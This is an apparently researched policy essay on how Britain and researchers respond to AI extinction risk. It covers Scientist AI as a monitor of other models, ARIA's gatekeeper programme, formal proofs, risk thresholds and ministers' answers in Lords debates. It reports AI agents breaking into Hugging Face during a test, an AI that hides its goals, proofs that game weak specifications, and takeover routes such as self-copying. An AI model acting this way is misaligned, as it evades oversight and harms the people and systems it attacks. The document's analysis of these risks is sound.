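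Yoshua Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, relies on a different kind of check. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It would consider many theories that fit the evidence instead of committing to one. Suppose another AI proposes to release a new chemical. One theory, which is 90% likely to be true, implies that the chemical is harmless. Another, which is 10% likely, implies a 50% chance of disaster. A system that used only the more likely theory would calculate no risk, while Scientist AI would calculate a 5% risk and block the release if the limit were 1%.

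Scientist AI would therefore offer an estimated limit on risk, not a proof that harm is impossible. Its estimates should improve with more computing power, but people would have to trust a large neural network to make them properly. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, they would only have to trust a simple proof checker. But Scientist AI could assess actions for which nobody can write a formal rule. Bengio and his co-authors say more research is needed to establish whether it could guarantee absolute safety, especially against an AI that hides its goals.

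Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's formal safety case for using such a system to watch and block other models. The long-term plan would be a large undertaking because it involves training the system from scratch by a method quite unlike the one companies now use, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025).

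### What Britain has paid for

The British state has invested in guaranteed safe AI through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious science. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024. ARIA (2024) said the aim was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing a power grid or planning clinical trials. Successful examples were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

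ARIA has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and put the £18 million it had set aside for it into software for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

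It then dropped a planned round of funding for grids and other physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but rapid progress proved this wrong, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient to AI, for example by securing the software that runs critical infrastructure.

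This is a reasonable use of the money, since better-defended infrastructure would make an AI takeover harder. But it is a retreat from the original aim of controlling powerful AI itself. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists university teams working on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of their work. PSAL Oxford has published a method for coordinating many devices on a power grid, and has shown how data centres could help keep the grid's frequency steady. ARIA has no gatekeeper for a frontier model, and it has cancelled the work that might have produced one.

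The largest current effort is ARIA's £20 million funding call for security software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA expects to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to its *funding opportunities* page. A separate team will try to break what they build. In early December 2026, ARIA was still promising on its website to announce the successful teams from the first round "in the coming months".

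Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep both positions. In her House of Commons letter about the Hugging Face attack, Dame Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect ARIA's independence. That independence matters because an agency that develops ways to verify AI may produce findings that AI companies dislike.

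### Cheaper proofs

ARIA's new plan depends on AI greatly reducing the effort needed for proofs. People have proved important properties of seL4, the core of an operating system, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as "gargantuan". It was worthwhile, because in an American military project that included a crewed helicopter, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by experts. However, Ammann notes that the effort needed for such proofs has tended to rise steeply as systems get larger.

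AI is well suited to this work because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. An AI that nobody trusts can write the proof, and if the checker accepts it, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. AI systems have also become much better at finding proofs. In 2020 the best system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection, and by 2022 another reached 82.6%. The leading companies' models now produce original mathematics.

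The same method works for machines such as grid controllers. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains how a computer can search for a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, that proves a model meets its specification. Engineers used to design these functions by hand from their knowledge of the physics.

Even if proofs become easy to produce, people still have to judge what to prove. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order. A proof checker would accept a program that deletes everything, since an empty list is in order, and an AI under pressure to produce proofs might well write one. Ammann expects people to spend more of their time examining specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. That is a better use of experts' time than reading millions of lines of code, but it is also the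 hardest part of the problem.

### Could the method reach frontier AI?

Some researchers doubt that anyone could model the real world well enough to prove an AI safe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, who warns that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. New physics is a remote worry for a grid controller, but human behaviour is a more serious one for a general-purpose AI, because it affects the world mainly through people.

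Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, even if nobody writes them down. They also argue that if an AI could predict the world well enough to take it over, people could build an adequate model too. This last argument is weaker, because the AI's knowledge might exist only inside a network that nobody can read. The AI would also need only one plan that worked, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it might try.

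They suggest proving safety for a whole range of human behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. This could work for a self-driving car, which can allow for a pedestrian moving in any direction at up to running speed. It is much less useful for a chatbot that gives advice. If the model allows for every possible human response, some responses will be disastrous, and the verifier will reject every answer. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that AI could learn models that people can formally analyse, but this is still a research proposal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such models in its agenda and describes them as "challenging to construct".

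Harm is hard to specify for similar reasons. People disagree about whether some outcomes are harmful, and a powerful AI may exploit any gap between the formal definition of harm and what people meant by it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow rules, or with rules stricter than safety requires. They also mention assistance games as a possible source of specifications.

Disagreement is less of a problem when the harm to be prevented is extinction. But even a simple rule against causing extinction would require a definition of "causing" and a way to tell which of today's actions might lead to extinction years later. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with easier problems, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

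The size of frontier models is another obstacle. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a tool that divides a neural network's possible inputs into regions where the network behaves simply, then checks each region for stability. It finds the regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. But the paper also proves that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so the hardest cases will probably always be impractical. Better AI would not solve this, because some true statements about a network probably have no short proof. The test problems used to compare such tools are also small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions. Another small network approximates the drone's physics, so even a perfect proof would apply only to that approximation.

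Engineers can work around this by training a network to be easy to verify, as Kamal and colleagues did, or by checking its outputs instead of verifying the network itself. They can also turn some of what a network has learned into ordinary code. *The Singapore Consensus* compares this to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but could not write down how she recognises her mother. These methods suit tasks with clear rules, but much of what makes frontier models valuable, such as giving advice or managing a project, is hard to reduce to rules.

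A company that waits for proofs may lose to one that does not. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the costs to fall once engineers can reuse the same specifications and tools for many systems. Proof need not slow a system down, either, since Kamal's controller responds almost instantly once trained. But the first company to develop the tools would still bear most of the cost while its competitors kept improving. ARIA's programme had to change course because frontier AI was advancing too fast. A law that applied to every company would remove much of the disadvantage, at least within one country.

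### Proof as a condition of permission

A government could now require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can rely on tests, limits on what the system can reach, and human supervision, as well as proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk or capability, AI developers should have to demonstrate safety, as developers of aircraft and nuclear power stations already do. The regulator would need the power to reject a weak case, and would have to say how much risk is acceptable.

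Russell has proposed making this more specific with red lines, meaning things no AI system may do. His examples include copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and helping terrorists to make biological weapons. Before releasing a system, developers would have to show that it stayed within these lines. If a company said it did not understand its model well enough to show this, Russell would treat that as a reason to refuse permission, not to relax the rule.

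Red lines avoid the need for a complete definition of harm. An AI that tried to take over would probably have to cross at least one of them, even though they do not mention extinction. They would not give complete protection, because an AI might gain power legally by making itself indispensable. Some would also need careful wording. For example, security companies break into computers with their customers' permission, so a rule against breaking into computers would have to distinguish authorised attacks from others.

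Whether such a rule amounted to a ban would depend on the evidence that the government demanded.

| Requirement | Could developers of frontier AI meet it now? |
|---|---|
| Submit a safety case based on tests and safeguards | Yes, though the regulator might reject it |
| Show that the model very rarely crosses a red line | Doubtful for some lines, including hacking |
| Prove that a separate device enforces one narrow rule | Sometimes |
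| Prove that the model never crosses a red line | No |

The second requirement would already be hard to meet, given GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's simulations. OpenAI could reply that some safeguards were off, but it would then have to show that those safeguards were reliable. The requirement would therefore put the burden of proof on the company without calling for a mathematical proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to the approval of new medicines, and argue that strict rules would make companies invest heavily in safety. But regulators approve medicines by weighing evidence from clinical trials, including the remaining risks and the benefits, and do not require mathematical proof of safety. The comparison therefore supports requiring a safety case better than it supports requiring proof. The argument for proof is stronger when a failure could kill everyone, because regulators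 can withdraw a bad medicine but could not reverse extinction. A government that accepted this argument would in effect be banning frontier AI until such proofs were possible, and should say so openly.

A safety case could also come too late if the law required it only before a product went on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and AI that improves itself might become dangerous in the lab before any customer could use it. To address loss of control, the law would have to require a safety case before a company trained its most capable models or gave them access to its own research systems. The company would not yet have a finished model to test, so it would have to base its case mainly on containment, monitoring and a commitment to stop if the model crossed a red line.

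## What would count as an adequate government response?

A government has responded adequately if it could find out that a developer was about to put everyone's lives at serious risk, and could stop the developer in time. People disagree about how large the risk must be before a government should step in. Safety regulators set limits for an industry, economists weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. These three standards lead to different conclusions about whether to restrict AI development, but together they suggest five tests that anyone can apply to a government's record.

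### The limits for dangerous industries

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three bands. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats an activity as normally unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. For workers the limit is 1 in 1,000. Below one in a million the risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE rarely asks for more precautions. In between, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the activity's benefits, provided the operator assesses it properly, keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable and reviews it regularly.

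These limits are guidelines, and most industries stay far below them. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year.

Extinction by AI would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens, and the two figures can be compared directly. Hubinger's estimate was over 10% within a decade. If we take it as exactly 10% and assume the same risk every year, the annual risk is 1 − 0.9<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 1.05%, which is roughly 100 times HSE's limit for the public. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates and compares them with a stricter threshold that Russell has suggested for extinction.

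| Chance of extinction over ten years | Chance per year | Multiple of HSE's limit (1 in 10,000) | Multiple of Russell's threshold (1 in 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 1.05% | 105 | 1 million |
| 50% | 6.7% | 670 | 6.7 million |

Even if Hubinger is overestimating the risk tenfold, the risk would therefore still be ten times HSE's limit. It would be within the limit only if the chance of extinction over the decade were about 0.1% or less.

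The comparison also understates the problem, because HSE designed the limit for accidents that kill only some people. If an industry exposed everyone on Earth to a separate 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, about 830,000 people would die each year and humanity would continue. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of extinction causes the same number of deaths on average, but the deaths would all come at once and leave no survivors.

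HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide for inspectors of chemical sites, extends this limit to larger accidents by assuming that an accident killing ten times as many people must be a tenth as likely. Applied to 8.3 billion deaths, the rule would allow an extinction risk of at most 1 in 830 billion a year. No government could meet that standard, since asteroids alone pose a greater risk. HSE also says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations.

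PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that Stuart Russell, in testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, said the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar events, and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. He also told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Even that limit is arguably too high, because extinction is far more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown.

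Russell's threshold is a reasonable statement of what people would agree to, but no developer could show that it complied, so enforcing the threshold would ban superintelligence for now.

Aviation regulators cap the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly avoid stating an acceptable level of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that frontier developers more often use capability thresholds. For example, a company might tighten security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a rule determines when a safeguard starts, but not how much risk may remain once it is in place.

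LeCun would object that the comparison starts from an invented number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he considers any estimate a wild guess, though he thinks an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. HSE also warns that numerical estimates can mislead when regulators use them alone. Others would accept the numbers but reject a fixed limit because it ignores what people would lose without the technology.

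### What a precaution is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the value that American agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. He also notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

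In his model, society decides how much of its income to consume and how much to spend on reducing a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years. The baseline risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. For small amounts, the best share of GDP to spend each year is approximately

*s* ≈ (value of the lives that spending could save) − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years).

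Ten years from now, the remaining life of an average American will be worth about 120 times annual consumption per person. The first term is therefore 1% × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6, and the second is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.2. Subtracting the second from the first gives 40% of GDP. The approximation is inaccurate for a share this large, because people value each remaining dollar more as they give up consumption. The exact solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

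| Assumption | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years, not 10 | 16.9% |
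| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Only the last row gives any weight to future generations. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. Britain's economy is roughly £3 trillion, so 1% would be about £30 billion a year, over 80 times AISI's £360 million.

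In a third of the runs, however, the best choice was to spend nothing. This happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. At a risk of 0.1%, with the other assumptions unchanged, even the first dollar of spending isn't worthwhile. Jones has no data on how much each dollar reduces the risk, so the model is better evidence that large spending could be justified than that 8% or 16% is the right figure.

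The amount a government spends is also a poor measure of its response. In the table, the best share falls from 15.8% to 12.5% when spending becomes more effective, because less money is enough. A law that made companies pay for their own precautions could achieve a lot at little cost to the government.

Jones's standard can also conflict with HSE's. If the risk were 0.2% over ten years, it would be twice HSE's limit, which would normally rule the activity out. Under Jones's baseline, the optimal spending would still be zero, because the baseline takes AI development as given and compares only the costs and benefits of precautions.

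### The cost of waiting

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates how large a risk of immediate extinction a well-meaning planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. In one set of calculations, AI raises growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the planner accepts a 45% risk of extinction. The acceptable risk falls to 0.28% if extra wealth loses value somewhat faster, so that even unlimited wealth brings only a limited benefit, and to about 0.001% if it loses value faster still.

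Growiec and Prettner think most evidence on individual behaviour supports the lower figures, but they caution that economists have little basis for applying that evidence to humanity's survival. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify almost any policy on superintelligence, depending on which figure the analyst assumes.

Longer lives are a stronger argument for speed than greater wealth. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and the diseases that kill most of them. In the paper's simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy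 when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence extended average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never having one, but governments can also delay it. Even if superintelligence would end all death at once, a year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million more deaths, at 170,000 a day, or 0.75% of the world's population. On a simple count of lives, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. In Bostrom's fuller models, waiting is often the best choice too, usually for less than ten years, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

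His models consider only people already alive. Anyone who also values future generations would accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent them all from existing. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses her own operation, but a few companies would be choosing for everyone. HSE rejects pure cost-benefit reasoning for a related reason. Such reasoning sets no upper limit on the risk that one group may impose on another.

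### Policies that help whatever happens

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They argue that a democratic government needs reasons its citizens can accept before it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's guess is not enough. They also note that governments have to prioritise among risks, and do not worry much about an alien invasion, for example.

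*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, proposes a standard of resilience, meaning that society should be able to limit and absorb harm from any source. A hospital with secure computers and tested backups can recover from an attack whether it comes from a criminal, a hostile state or an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research that reduces uncertainty. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved companies, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

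A practical advantage of this standard is that people who disagree completely about superintelligence can support the same measures. But the standard is weakest against extinction, since nobody would be left to recover. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that no realistic defence could stop a superintelligence.

Unreliable probability estimates are also a poor argument against restrictions, since low estimates are no more reliable than high ones. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that the estimates have little empirical support, but says risk analysts have other ways of describing uncertainty. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does not treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Where the evidence is thin and the harm could be irreversible, it gives more weight to how bad the outcome would be and demands stricter controls.

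British governments have regulated much smaller dangers on this basis. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers introduced compulsory licences for companies that run certain adventure activities. Officials acknowledged that such activities had killed few people, but the public expected a very high standard of care.

### Five tests

The five tests below do not depend on any estimate of the chance of extinction. They set conditions for a government to control the risk. Passing them would not prove that the risk was tolerable, because a government could pass all five and still decide to let a company take a 10% chance of killing everyone.

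| Test | What would count as a pass |
|---|---|
| Does the government know what developers are building? | Officials can identify the most capable models in development, including those that companies use only internally |
| Can it compel disclosure? | The law requires developers to report test results, risks and incidents, and punishes false or missing reports |
| Can it stop a dangerous project? | A named authority can halt training or internal use within days, without new legislation |
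| Will it act before the danger arrives? | The powers are in force, and the government has decided in advance what evidence would make it use them |
| Does its reach cover the developers that matter? | Its laws, or agreements that bind other states, apply to every company that can build frontier AI |

All three standards require **knowledge**. HSE wants a proper assessment of the risk, Jones's recommended spending ranges from nothing to over 20% of GDP depending on the size of the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty. Officials need information from inside the companies because, as the Hugging Face attack showed, a model can do harm before it goes on sale. A government could pass this test with a complete list of models and still not understand how they would behave.

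Companies hold most of the relevant evidence, and the company with the worst results has the most reason to keep them private. Britain requires the operators of its most hazardous chemical sites to submit a safety report showing that they have taken all the measures necessary to prevent a major accident. A similar power to require **disclosure** from AI developers would put the burden of explanation on them. It would not reveal problems that the developers had missed or that AI-written reports had hidden from them.

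A limit on risk has no force unless somebody can **stop** an activity that exceeds it. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would each like to stop racing but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, voluntary promises are least reliable when stopping matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, so they would probably object to this test more than to the others, although a power to halt projects restricts nobody until a government uses it. The test does not cover whether officials would use the power well. They might never use it, or might halt a careful company and leave a reckless one in front.

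The fourth test is **timing**, meaning whether a government acts before a disaster. According to Whitworth, an unnamed chief executive told Russell that governments would not regulate effectively without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Regulators have often learned from accidents, but they could not learn from one that caused human extinction. Legislation is also slow compared with AI progress. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, it will grow 32-fold during the 18 months that a government might take to draft and pass a law. A government that passes this test may still respond to a false alarm or restrict the wrong thing, because nobody knows when the danger will arrive.

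A strict law achieves little if the dangerous project is in another country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Britain is at a disadvantage on **reach** because most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. It can still extend its influence by setting conditions for companies that operate or sell in Britain and by making agreements with other states. This test covers only the developers that matter now, but someone could steal a frontier model, or cheaper training could let a company that no government was watching build one.

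## What have British ministers said when asked about extinction?

In January 2026 members of the House of Lords asked ministers in two debates to acknowledge that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Neither minister who replied used the word "extinction". By early December the AI minister had said he was "incredibly worried", and the prime minister had told MPs that AI might get beyond human control. Ministers now accept far more of the danger than they did and speak about it more urgently, but they still have not committed to a law on frontier AI. Most of the arguments they give for their approach suit other dangers better than extinction.

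### Lord Fairfax's three requests

Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the debate of 8 January by calling superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and saying he thought there might be only five years left to deal with it. He argued that the leading companies were racing to build machines that could improve themselves, that the companies admitted the danger, and that such a machine would stop anyone from switching it off. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he also told peers that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% to 25%. If he meant the 25% given by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, he overstated it, because that figure was for things going "really, really badly".

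Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, hoped regulators could identify deliberate harm fairly easily but thought unintended or reckless harm would be harder to detect. She said developers grow modern AI systems instead of assembling them piece by piece, so even they do not understand what they have made. She asked the government for its analysis of the risk and its plan for dealing with it, and said trusting in companies' good intentions was "not an appropriate strategy".

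Lord Leong, a government whip, replied for the government.

| What Fairfax asked the government to do | What Leong said | Did he agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction | Superintelligence could pose risks, its timing is uncertain, and the government is preparing for the possibility of rapid progress | No, and he did not mention extinction |
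| Prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain | The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models, and regulators should deal with most AI where people use it | No |
| Champion an international agreement to prohibit it | Britain leads discussions on AI at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations | No, although he supported cooperation on standards and testing |

Leong mainly argued that without a shared scientific understanding of these systems, governments could underreact to threats or overcorrect and hold back innovation. That is a good reason to pay for research but a weaker one to delay a decision, because a government can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. He also described the warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, as a call for responsibility, not panic or science fiction. McCallum had indeed distanced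 himself from Hollywood scenarios, but Leong's summary left out the more specific danger Fairfax had asked about.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether the government was giving "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked which of them the government should regulate. He said ministers were still trying to find out what was best, and that in his personal view a single bill would struggle to cover everything. So in January 2026 the government was still undecided about rules for developers. According to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, officials were still admitting nine months later that the government had not decided how or when to act.

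### Regulation at the point of use

On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked how the government planned to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, replied that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable", according to Hansard. She said the AI Security Institute would look for pathways towards it and existing regulators would use the institute's findings. Hunt quoted the institute's warning that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Lloyd said the government took the institute's advice very seriously, and that the vast majority of AI should be regulated "at the point of use".

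Hunt had asked about development, so Lloyd's reply did not answer his question. The policy she described is still sensible for most AI. The same model might be harmless when it drafts letters but dangerous when it reads cancer scans, and the medicines regulator knows more about cancer scans than a general AI regulator would. Lloyd cited that regulator's work on medical devices and guidance on data protection from the Information Commissioner's Office as examples.

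Superintelligence might do its damage before it has any ordinary users, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A regulator that waits for a hospital or a bank to adopt the system would then act too late. Clement-Jones raised another objection three days later, when he told Lloyd that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. Leong had said that its users' regulators should oversee "most" AI, and Lloyd said "the vast majority". Both phrases allow for exceptions, and the peers were asking about the few systems that might become superintelligent.

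Lord Browne of Ladyton, another Labour peer, asked Lloyd to assure the House that the existing regulatory structures were adequate. She agreed that regulators needed expertise and described what the government was doing to provide it, but she did not give the assurance. More expertise would not be enough, because the regulators she and Leong named deal with medicines, personal data, finance and online content. Each might catch some of the harm a frontier model does in its field, but none is responsible for deciding whether a company may train a more dangerous model. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, also Labour, said he doubted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, could take on superintelligence, because it already had too much to do and its codes of conduct took a long time to write and were open to legal challenge.

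The best evidence against relying on existing regulators is *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, on which Labour has a majority. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to examine models, controls on training and internal use, and power to order a halt.

Lloyd was just as guarded about new laws. Clement-Jones reminded her that Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" for the companies developing the most powerful models, and that 18 months after the election the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft bill. She replied that ministers "do not speculate on legislation" before future parliamentary sessions. Lloyd declined to repeat what Liz Kendall, the head of her department, had told a committee the month before.

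Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, suggested a different way to begin. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of human embryology. Her committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep one alive for only about two. The rule lasted 40 years. Harding worried that the AI Security Institute studies what models do, but nobody has the job of saying what they ought to do. Lloyd responded by praising the institute's research, which did not address her concern. The comparison has limits, since embryologists were not competing for trillions of dollars and most of them accepted the rule. But Warnock's experience shows that a limit is easier to agree on while it does not yet restrict researchers' work, and that this opportunity disappears as the technology approaches the limit.

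### Leadership as protection

Hunt returned on 29 January with a debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. He said that he was no Luddite and supported investment in AI. He argued that companies had made superintelligence their explicit goal, and that each felt compelled to go faster because the others were doing so. He said that no state, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its infrastructure or weapons. He pointed out that governments had agreed on arms control during the Cold War, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if everyone else joined in.

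Foster made the most direct request of the month. According to Hansard (2026), she asked the government to formally recognise the "extinction risk from superintelligent AI" as a national security priority and to lead international efforts to ban superintelligence. Like Hunt and Fairfax, she thanked ControlAI for its support, so the similarity between their requests is partly due to one campaign, though that does not affect whether ministers answered them.

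Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, but asked when the government would consult on regulating general-purpose AI and whether it would give the AI Security Institute legal powers. Another peer, Stevenson, wanted Lloyd to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

Lloyd gave none of them a direct answer. She neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium, did not mention extinction, and said she could not speculate about legislation. She did say that AI must remain "secure and controllable", and that the AI Security Institute was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control. She closed by arguing that Britain's ambition to be "a global leader in the development and deployment of AI" was "the way that will keep us safest of all". She said it mattered who built the models, the data and the infrastructure, because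 the country's resilience depended on being competitive.

Leadership in AI could protect Britain from some risks. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, argued on 8 January that a state which cannot inspect or stop using the systems it relies on has lost its sovereignty. She was thinking of defence contracts with American firms, and a stronger domestic industry would reduce Britain's reliance on them. A country with expertise also has more influence over international standards. For example, companies let the AI Security Institute test their models partly because its staff are good at it.

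Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, argued that superintelligence was probably a "winner-takes-all" technology, and that a moratorium observed only by the West might let North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first. This is a serious objection to Britain or its allies stopping alone, but it assumes that the winner could control the superintelligence. If nobody knows how to do that, whoever builds it first has no protection from it, and neither does anyone else.

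Lloyd's argument has the same weakness. In addition, the leadership she described would give ministers little say over what happens inside the laboratories where the danger would arise. It consisted largely of supporting start-ups, building data centres and teaching people to use AI, which may be good for the economy. Leong had told the Lords three weeks earlier that American companies were the main providers of frontier models, and that Britain relied on agreements with them for access. If Britain became another competitor at the frontier, it would add to the pressure Hunt had described.

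### Cyber defence as an answer to loss of control

By September Andy Burnham was prime minister and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was attending Cabinet. In her House of Commons letter of 4 September about the Hugging Face attack, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government still thought voluntary commitments from AI companies were enough, or was considering statutory requirements.

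Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days later. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded to the warnings by writing to the prime minister and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD to call for a treaty, which was close to what Hunt had wanted in January. The prime minister acknowledged that there were "risks", a term broad enough to cover both fraud and human extinction.

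Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September to ask about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the overriding priority was the safety and security of the British people, and that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This was more open than Lloyd's answers, since the full range must include new laws, but it committed him to nothing and gave no indication of whether the government would legislate.

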